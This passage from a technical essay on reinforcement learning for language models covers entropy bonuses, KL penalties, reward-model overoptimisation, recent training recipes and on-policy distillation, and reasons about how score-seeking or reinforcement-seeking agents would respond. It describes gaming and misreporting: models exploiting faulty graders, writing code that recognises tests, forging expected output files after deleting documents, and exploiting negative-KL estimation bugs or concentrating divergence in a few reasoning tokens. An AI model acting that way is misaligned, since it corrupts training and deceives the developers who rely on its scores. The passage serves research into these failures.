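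Some researchers still use entropy terms. Jin and colleagues tested an adaptive bonus, proposed by He and colleagues in 2025, that switches on only when entropy falls below a threshold. With the threshold set to the model's entropy before training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was higher than in the run without a bonus. *Policy Split* (2026) trains a model to answer in a normal mode and a high-entropy mode, and adds an entropy term to the advantage in the high-entropy mode. A coefficient of 0.03 worked best on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds strong results both with and without explicit bonuses.

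### Whether a policy games the bonus

Verma explains entropy explosions by giving the model a motive. In this account, the model "discovers that being uncertain pays", spreads its probability everywhere, and so "games the entropy bonus", as another agent in the book gamed its reward. The comparison fits some forms of the bonus better than others.

When an entropy bonus is part of the loss, the code differentiates the entropy and raises the logits of rare tokens directly, including tokens that the policy has never written. The policy doesn't have to discover anything for this to happen, and the same gradient would flatten a bare list of 100,000 logits. By contrast, a policy learns to exploit a faulty test only after it writes an answer that does so. The checker then gives that answer a high score, and the update strengthens what produced it.

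*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) gives a mechanical explanation. The entropy gradient multiplies the change in each token's probability by 1 + log π, which is about −17 for a token with a probability of one in a hundred million. The paper argues that this factor amplifies a huge number of nearly impossible tokens and drives the policy towards the uniform distribution. The push on any one logit is smaller than the factor suggests, because it also shrinks in proportion to the token's probability, but there are tens of thousands of such tokens and they share weights. The explosions under DAPO are further evidence that the policy isn't pursuing the bonus, since there was no bonus in those runs.

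Verma's description fits better when the bonus is part of the reward. The robot that did the splits collected entropy rewards by prolonging the episode, and training strengthened the behaviour because it earned those rewards. Yang and colleagues warn that a language model can similarly inflate novelty rewards by writing incoherent text. Even in these cases, the behaviour could be a trained habit, since the experiments varied coefficients and algorithms but not what a model believed about the bonus.

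### What a reinforcement-seeker could do about entropy

When the bonus is part of the reward, a reinforcement-seeker could increase its reward by choosing improbable words, although a word that it reliably chose would stop being improbable. It could also steer towards topics where it is unsure how to continue, or write more, because −log π is never negative for a token. If the policy's entropy averaged 0.3 nats per token and α were 0.001, another 500 tokens would add about 0.15 to the reward, which is substantial when a right answer earns 1.

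When the bonus is in the loss, it raises the logits of rare tokens at a position by the same amount whichever token the agent writes there. An agent looking for whatever the update will strengthen therefore has a slight reason to prefer rare tokens. In the two-token example with α at 0.001, the bonus raises the rare token's logit by 0.0002 times the step size. Writing that token in an answer with an advantage of 1 raises it by 0.9 times the step size, about 4,500 times as much. The entropy term would matter to the choice only when the advantages were close to zero, as when every answer in a group has the same score.

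The agent's choices still determine the contexts in which the training code flattens the distribution, but the agent gets no credit for leading training to one context over another. To raise its entropy at a given position, the agent would have to remain undecided there, which is hard to do while reasoning towards a particular next word.

Cheng and colleagues' method pushes a token at an uncertain position up more if the answer is right and down less if the answer is wrong, so a reinforcement-seeker would benefit from making its important choices where it is unsure. Under SIREN, by contrast, the direction of the entropy push depends on whether the batch's average entropy is above or below its starting value. The agent would need to know that average to tell whether the update was about to make it more or less predictable.

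## How a policy can score low divergence without resembling its reference model

An agent that cared only about keeping the KL penalty small could reduce it to zero by copying the reference model exactly. A reinforcement-seeker also benefits from a high score, so it would depart from the reference model wherever doing so raised the score by more than the penalty. Its resemblance to the reference model would therefore depend on what a policy can do within a given number of nats of divergence.

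Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide to its reinforcement learning library TRL, recommends keeping the divergence between 0 and 10 nats so that the text stays close to what the reference model produces. But a policy can stay within that range while always doing something its reference model almost never does. Suppose the reference model behaves in some unusual way in a fraction p of its responses, and the policy always behaves that way but otherwise writes as the reference model would. The policy's divergence is then log(1/p), which is 10 nats if p is about one in 22,000.

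### Early evidence on divergence and overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. As they optimised policies against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

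gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning diverged much further for a similar improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

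Most of the reinforcement learning runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no KL penalty. Adding one gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve its gold score at that divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, only limiting how far the policy moved from its reference model. The paper warns that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

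Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a divergence budget the preference data can support. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they proved that

gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of quality, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The recommended budget grows with log(pM), so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. Experiments with best-of-n and a related method fitted the predicted form closely.

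Under this bound, a policy that diverges by ten nats could improve quality by up to 4.5 standard deviations. The part of the proof that concerns divergence relies only on the normal distribution, so the same limit would apply to how strongly a policy can select for a reward model's errors if they were normally distributed.

### Why an imitator cannot rule out a simple change of course

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined what a policy can do within a limit on divergence when the reference model is only an imitation of someone trustworthy. The title paraphrases the constraint that a KL penalty is meant to impose. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

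Low KL divergence from a close imitator of a person does not guarantee low divergence from the person. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, an imitator of that person presses it one time in a thousand, and a policy trained to stay near the imitator presses it equally often. The policy has zero divergence from the imitator, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes presses a button that the person never presses.

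The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that predicts the person's actions by Bayesian reasoning. The imitator considers every computer program that could be producing those actions and gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), so it favours simple explanations. According to the theorem, once something unprecedented and simple to describe has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and the level of reward sought, but not on how well the person behaved, how much data the imitator saw or how long the agent goes on acting.

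The proof starts from any program that could explain the person's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues add a clause to it: if the event has happened, stop imitating and pursue reward. Suppose the clause adds Δ bits. The new program then has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Because the event has never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other. Adding up over all programs, the imitator must give a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the change of course. A policy that makes the change with certainty therefore has a divergence of at most

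Δ × log 2 nats

This limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime. If the clause took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, which is large for one response but very small when spread over millions. An agent could also imitate its reference model until a suitable event occurred, and diverge only then. More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred in it, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

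No one can build this imitator, and real language models only loosely approximate it. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and its relevance to safety depends on the further assumption that near-maximal reward would involve dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues also find a problem with total variation distance, another common measure. They show that limiting it would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference policy were the trusted person.

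One proposed remedy is to change the imitator used as the reference model. A "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of those explanations is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Its proposers know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

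### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether the argument applies to a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a simulated teacher in a written conversation. The open-weight language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier rated the reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

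A fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the teacher found a strategy that earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. So the researchers built a budget into the network. At every token, the network set the fraction of its remaining nats to use, and the code mixed the new token probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that produced that divergence. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

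When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to stay silent when the teacher does. The teacher used much of its allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence, after which each further empty turn added almost no divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which fitted more replies into the transcript and again added most of its divergence just once. Ten nats were too few to make the silence reliable, but the teacher used nearly all of them trying and partly succeeded.

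GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred each teacher, with 95% confidence intervals of between 2 and 5 points either way:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

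Cohen and colleagues also trained teachers on transcripts of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The teachers gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change greatly even when its average divergence per token is low, so the researchers advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

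They also doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. Mixtral gives simple patterns more probability than people do, and reinforcement learning finds and amplifies them. The experiment does not confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence would be simple whatever reward it earned.

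We also can't infer from this result what an agent wants. The architecture kept the teacher within its KL limit, so the teacher didn't need to value staying close to the reference model. An agent that did value this would face a similar tradeoff. At β = 0.05, the penalty for 20 nats would be 1 point, so silence would be worthwhile if it earned more than 1 extra point of reward.

### Where the cost falls

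Staying silent added little to the KL penalty because both models predict each token from the same preceding text. When the policy generates something improbable, that text becomes part of the reference model's context, and a good predictor adjusts to it. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts another. A change in behavior can therefore incur a large penalty at the start and a small one from then on.

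Divergence measured in trained models is often similarly concentrated. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training and finds most of the divergence in the first few tokens of a response. Little further change is needed to produce a refusal, because a model that has begun to refuse will usually continue.

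*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines models trained to reason using automatically checked answers. It measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, on text written by the trained model. Divergence was almost zero at more than 83% of token positions in a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% in one trained with a more conservative method. Average divergence was highest near the beginning of responses and rose slightly again at the end, although individual responses had isolated peaks throughout.

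The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers gradually recovered the gains from training. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original's reduced its accuracy to the original level. Two models can therefore choose nearly all the same tokens and still differ greatly in performance. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this sparsity can arise without one.

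The safety training method described in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. It produces high divergence throughout both the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but leaves the model almost unchanged on general ones.

Reasoning models usually write out their thinking before they answer, so most of their divergence from the reference model can occur early, in the reasoning. Suppose a model is solving a programming task, and its reasoning settles on writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. The reference model might reach that decision once in 3,000 attempts, but given reasoning that has already reached it, the reference model may well write the same code. The decision then adds about 8 nats to the policy's divergence, and the program adds almost nothing, however long it is. Measuring divergence over the program alone, given the reasoning,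 would show the two models in close agreement.

This application to reasoning is an inference from the mechanism. The closest measurement is in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains models to assess a conversation in writing before they decide how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned models is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision and then fades. Both models differ from the original base model throughout, because the base model starts answering immediately. The experiment covered safety decisions rather than cheating, so it supports the general pattern but does not test the programming example.

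Reasoning cannot eliminate the divergence that cheating requires. If the reference model would cheat in one response out of 3,000, counting every line of reasoning that could lead there, a policy that always cheats must diverge by at least 8 nats in total. But reasoning can confine that divergence to a few tokens, and if the code uses k3 in the loss, the deduction at each of them cannot exceed β. Once the reasoning has settled on a plan, an agent that values closeness to the reference model also has a reason to carry it out, since abandoning the plan halfway would probably be the less likely continuation.

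In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice. The commenter suggests checking that a response looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a high-level summary. A summary of the silent conversations would look strange even though most of their tokens don't. But the commenter notes that a strange summary may not be improbable, and that someone would need to test this.

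### Rare responses with extreme scores

The teacher changed its behavior in nearly every conversation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies policies that instead behave like the reference model almost all the time and get most of their extra score from a few extreme responses. The title comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

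Kwa and colleagues proved that if the distribution of scores under the reference model is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth and financial returns are common examples.

The construction raises the probability of extreme scores by a tiny amount. Suppose the reference model produces a response with a score of 10,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises its average score by about 10 points with a divergence of only about 0.006 nats. In a heavy-tailed distribution, there are always more extreme scores that would give a larger gain in average score per unit of divergence.

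If true quality has a light tail, a small divergence can change average quality only slightly, so almost all of the extra score must come from errors in the reward model. The policy is then about as useful as the reference model, despite its enormous score. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are also light-tailed and are independent of quality, the optimal policy's average quality instead rises without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

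"Catastrophic Goodhart" looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. The paper then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

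In the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, a policy could not reach extreme scores with only a small divergence. But their search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. They also think that, in practice, errors are not independent of quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation, which should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on quality. One remedy they suggest is bounding the reward. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 has a bounded reward, so it cannot produce extreme scores.

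The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that someone who saw only the policy's actions might struggle to tell it from the reference model. A commenter objects that a policy normally has to produce the extreme responses during training to learn them, so developers should notice the outlier scores. The exception, which the commenter considers much more speculative, would be a model that seeks a high score, works out how the reward function behaves and produces an extreme response without having tried it before. Such a model would incur almost no KL penalty as long as it exploited the reward function only rarely.

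### When the estimated divergence is negative

In all these cases the training code measures the divergence correctly. The measurement can also be wrong, because an estimate from sampled tokens is valid only if the tokens are drawn from the policy's own probabilities. According to Hugging Face's FAQ, some settings break this condition and can make the estimated KL negative. Subtracting a negative penalty then increases the policy's reward.

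One such setting is a minimum response length, which makes the sampler ignore the end marker until the response is long enough. The forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes a version of the FAQ in which the policy exploits this by giving the end marker a very high probability and every other token a very low one. (The FAQ's current wording has the two reversed, which would not have this effect.)

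Suppose the reference model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at some position, and the policy gives it 0.99 while keeping the other tokens in their usual proportions. The true divergence at that position is about 6.8 nats. But the end marker cannot be sampled, and every token that can be has a log-ratio of −4.6. Over 20 such tokens, with β at 0.05, the KL term adds 4.6 points to the policy's reward, while the reward model scores the same text as before.

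Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, creates a similar opportunity. The policy can move probability to tokens that the sampler will never draw, which lowers the log-ratios of the tokens it does draw. The version of the FAQ quoted in the thread also mentions padding, the filler that code adds to shorter responses in a batch. If the code includes this filler in the calculation, the policy can receive a bonus by giving it a low probability.

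Hugging Face notes in its FAQ that such a bug can be much easier to exploit than the actual reward is to learn, and recommends turning off minimum lengths and restricted sampling. The FAQ gives no measurements from affected runs. In *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports highly negative KL while training a model to answer questions, but negative KL alone is not enough to identify the cause.

A reinforcement-seeker that knew about the bug would have a reason to exploit it, but an agent that valued actually resembling its reference model would have a reason not to.

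### Whether valuing the penalty would preserve behaviour

A heavy enough KL penalty does keep a policy's behaviour close to the reference model's. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training on coding tasks with a grader that the model could exploit. Without regularisation, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited doing so. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful change as well, so accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

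With a lighter penalty, the price of unusual behaviour is low. The table shows the deduction for always behaving in a way that the reference model rarely does, if the code subtracts the full log-ratio from the reward:

| How often the reference model behaves this way | Divergence | Deduction at β = 0.05 | Deduction at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 responses | 4.6 nats | 0.23 | 0.005 |
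| Once in 22,000 | 10 nats | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Once in a billion | 20.7 nats | 1.04 | 0.021 |

When a right answer earns 1 point and β is 0.001, a reinforcement-seeker would accept even behaviour from the last row if it raised the chance of success by more than about two percentage points. Always writing the gibberish sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would incur a much larger penalty: 67 points at β = 0.05 and 1.34 points at β = 0.001, both more than a right answer earns. An agent that wanted to keep the penalty small would therefore have a strong reason to write like its reference model, but at β = 0.001 it would have little reason to avoid cheating in fluent, ordinary-looking text.

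## How much weight these terms carry in current training

A KL penalty can give a reinforcement-seeker a reason to resemble its reference model only if developers use one, and many no longer do when they train models to use tools. In a 2026 lecture, Lambert said the penalty was disappearing from recipes for this kind of training, citing GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI; the Kimi models, from Moonshot AI; and TMax, a family of small models that operate a computer through its command line.

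### Recipes with and without a reference model

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model, describes starting from a variant of GRPO with a KL term and removing that term "to accelerate RL improvement". The report describes this change for the stage that trains reasoning, where a checker or judge model marks each answer right or wrong. The formula for the next stage, which trains the model as a coding and search agent, also has no KL term and contains only each response's score minus the group average.

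The objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for a model with about a trillion parameters, has no frozen reference model either. It does penalize a squared log-ratio, but that ratio compares the policy being trained with the one that generated the current batch of responses. Lambert says the same of the whole series from K2 to K3, and *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the last model.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0. Lambert, a co-author, says the team also tried a small KL penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. With β at 0, reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 21% to 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

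These settings continue a decline from the values in earlier examples:

| Training code or model | β against a frozen reference model |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of OpenAI's Reddit summarisation work | 0.05 |
| Open-instruct, the library on which TMax is built | 0.05, in the loss |
| The verl library's default | 0.001 |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | No KL term |
| Kimi K2.5 | No reference model |
| TMax | 0 |

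The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the same β can have a much weaker effect in the loss than in the reward.

In training on human preferences, by contrast, Lambert's textbook calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation and says that most RLHF implementations still used it as of 2026. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty then discourages the model from unlearning whatever that round taught, including any habit of exploiting a grader.

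Lambert attributes the split to automatic checks being much harder to overoptimise than reward models. That can't be the whole explanation, since Moonshot uses the same objective when other language models judge open-ended responses. To discourage the policy from gaming those judges, its developers have moved the protection into the grading itself by varying the rubrics that the judges apply.

All of these developers publish their models' weights. Their recipes are weak evidence about closed laboratories, which may train quite differently.

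### Limits on drift from the model that wrote the samples

All three recipes drop the reference model but still limit drift between the policy being updated and the model that generated the responses. PPO's clipping already limited this drift, but long tasks make it harder to control. A TMax episode can include 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. The training code does not wait for slow episodes to finish, so it can train the policy on responses from a version up to four updates old.

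A policy can appear to drift even when its weights haven't changed, because developers generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Ivison and colleagues found that computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest disagreements for Qwen 3.5. The GLM-5 team traced a more serious failure to the routine that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Fast versions did not always select the same tokens, and when the team used them, performance fell drastically within a few training steps and entropy dropped sharply. A slightly slower, deterministic version fixed the problem.

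Lambert thinks these runs now break because of drift from the sampling model, not from the starting model. He reports that instability in TMax increased once episodes exceeded ten turns and was absent below five.

The usual remedy is to mask a token, which means excluding it from the update, when the two probabilities disagree too much. GLM-5 masks a token if the training software's probability is less than half or more than twice the sampling software's. (The report calls this threshold β and sets it to 2, but it has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.) TMax uses DPPO, a method that looks at the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, with a threshold of 0.1. The two rules can disagree:

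| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | GLM-5's rule | TMax's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 0.0015 | Mask | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.05 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.15 | Keep | Mask |

The case for using differences is that ratios become very noisy for rare tokens, where a tiny numerical error can double a probability.

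Kimi K2.5 masks tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Its developers found this essential for stability on long tasks with many tool calls. They also subtract a penalty for each token:

τ × [log(π/π_old)]²

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch and τ is the penalty's weight. Apart from a factor of two, the penalty is the k2 estimator in the loss, with the sampling policy in place of the reference model. So Lambert is right that the recipe has no reference penalty, but it does penalise a form of divergence from the sampling policy.

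When the sampling policy replaces the reference model, the comparison restarts with every batch, so the penalty no longer measures total drift from the starting model. Suppose each batch raises a token's probability by 20%, about as much as PPO's clipping normally allows. After 35 batches, the token can go from 0.1% to more than 50%, even though no single update is large. Its log-ratio against the starting model would then exceed 6 nats. TMax trains for 500 steps, which is more than enough for such a change.

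These limits also give an agent little reason to choose some words over others. The agent is itself the sampling policy, so as it writes, no token is further from that policy than any other. A reinforcement-seeker might still prefer words it already finds probable, since ratio-based rules are more likely to mask rare tokens, and the score has no effect on masked tokens. But that would be a reason to keep behaving as it does now, whether or not it still resembled the model that training started from.

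With no reference penalty, a reinforcement-seeker and a score-seeker have almost the same goal. A KL term in the loss matters most when every response to a prompt has the same score, and TMax removes even that case. Such groups contribute no gradient when the KL coefficient β is 0, so the code discards them and samples more prompts.

In one test, Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state", created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. The attempt scored zero. The model was thinking about its grader, but a model that wants the score and one that wants the reinforcement that follows could both behave this way. The tests also do not establish that training caused the behaviour.

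### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained at β = 0 does not necessarily move far from its starting model. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which the score climbed over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the starting model rose for a time and then fluctuated. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning inherently tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model.

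The main experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o.

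The researchers trained dozens of language models with different settings, then tested each on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. At the best trade-offs each method achieved, reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but caused more forgetting, especially in mathematics.

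The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found was KL(π_ref‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, where π_ref is the original model. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Lambert quotes this figure in his lecture and textbook, but it comes from a much smaller experiment in which a three-layer network classified images.

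That network first learned two tasks from 500 images each: recognising items of clothing, and answering a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so 2 was an acceptable answer to a picture of an 8. The researchers then trained it further on the parity task alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because each picture of a digit had several acceptable answers, the network could succeed in many ways, as a language model can phrase a solution in many ways.

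For the language models the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. The direction of the divergence made little difference in the small network, where KL(π‖π_ref) had an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed had lower R² values, from 0.34 to 0.58.

To find out why reinforcement learning stays closer, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The methods differed in whether the model learned from its own responses and whether training also pushed it away from wrong ones:

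| Source of responses | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives right answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers 0, so it learns only from right answers, yet it behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which compares fixed right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, which both train on the model's own samples, reached a given accuracy with less divergence than the other two methods, so learning from mistakes does not explain the difference.

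Training on the model's own samples is not necessary to limit forgetting, though. For the small network, the researchers could calculate which fully correct set of answers was closest to the original model's output. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on how far the final policy had moved from the original model, and sampling from the model is one way to keep that distance small.

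An example shows why sampling has this effect. Suppose the original model writes a right answer X 40% of the time, another right answer Y 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If it keeps only its right answers and rescales their probabilities, it will always be right, writing X 80% of the time and Y 20%, with a divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. If a teacher's dataset contains only Y, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards always writing Y, which is also always right but has a divergence of 2.30 nats.

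Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, an idealised policy gradient converges to the nearest fully successful policy. The theorem requires each update to fit the rescaled distribution almost exactly, and it restricts which policies the model can represent in a way that neural networks do not generally satisfy. Ordinary gradient steps also favour answers that are already common, as the research on entropy collapse found, so a real policy would probably write X more than 80% of the time. Even if it always wrote X, the divergence would be only 0.92 nats.

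Staying close to the original model earns no reward. In a group of ten responses with four copies of a correct response X, one of another correct response Y, and five wrong answers, GRPO gives each copy of X and Y the same advantage of 1. Training strengthens X more often only because the model writes X more often. A reinforcement-seeker that could write either would gain nothing by choosing the one its original model preferred. The trained model may therefore stay close to where it started even though the update doesn't measure closeness.

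The nearest successful policy can also be a bad one. If a coding task has a faulty test that only a cheating program can pass, every fully successful policy cheats, so a preference for nearby policies would not stop a model from learning to cheat.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the largest training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models or reinforcement learning on samples from an older policy, which is common in training for long tasks with tools.

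### When closeness is the whole signal

In on-policy distillation, by contrast, closeness to another model is the only thing that training rewards. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The student's advantage for a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

This is the negative of the log-ratio, with the teacher as the reference model. The method amounts to removing the score from the standard objective and setting β to 1, a thousand times verl's default. Suppose that at some position the probabilities are as follows:

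| Token | Teacher | Student | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The update makes A rarer and B more common until the student's probabilities match the teacher's, at which point every advantage is zero. Every token supplies a training signal, whereas an ordinary grader gives one score for a whole response.

GLM-5's developers use this method as the last stage of training. The model first goes through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation, and each can damage skills learned in earlier stages. To recover those skills, the developers use the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and draw prompts from each teacher's training data. They generate one response per prompt instead of 32, because the advantage comes from the teacher rather than from comparing responses.

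Their formula computes each token's advantage from that token's log-ratio alone, so it follows the partial gradient that Tang and Munos described, which ignores the token's effect on later tokens.

Other developers use separate models as teachers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), a paper on making attention more efficient, summarises several cases. Some developers have used the method to pass reasoning skills from a larger model to a smaller one. Others, including Xiaomi, have used several teachers to combine independently trained skills. NVIDIA used multiple teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, alongside supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning.

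An agent in such a stage would reach the same policy whether it pursued reinforcement or closeness to the teacher, though the two goals can lead it to different tokens at a given moment. In the table, the teacher writes A most often, but a reinforcement-seeker would choose B because the student writes B too rarely. As with a KL penalty in the reward, it could not settle on B, because always writing B would lower B's advantage to −1.20.

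When the teacher is a larger model, staying close to it does not keep the agent close to its own earlier behavior. GLM-5 comes nearer to doing that because its teachers are earlier versions of the same model. But the relevant version depends on the prompt, so an agent that wanted reinforcement would have to imitate its reasoning-stage version on some tasks and its conversational version on others.

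A student model that seeks high scores has none to seek in this stage, because no grader affects the update. It may not detect this, since the prompts come from the same sets as the graded tasks. If it produces an answer that the old grader would score highly but the teacher would rarely have written, training makes that answer less likely. If the teacher learned to exploit that grader, the update strengthens the same exploit in the student, even though no grader is scoring it any more.

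## How the two agents would behave differently, and what has been measured

In most training episodes, a score-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker would write the same thing, because the score determines almost all of the update. Their choices can differ when the KL penalty is large enough to matter, when scores tie, and when there is no training. Nobody has observed either agent in pure form, so the predictions in the four cases below follow from the definitions and the arithmetic.

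### An exploit the reference model would almost never write

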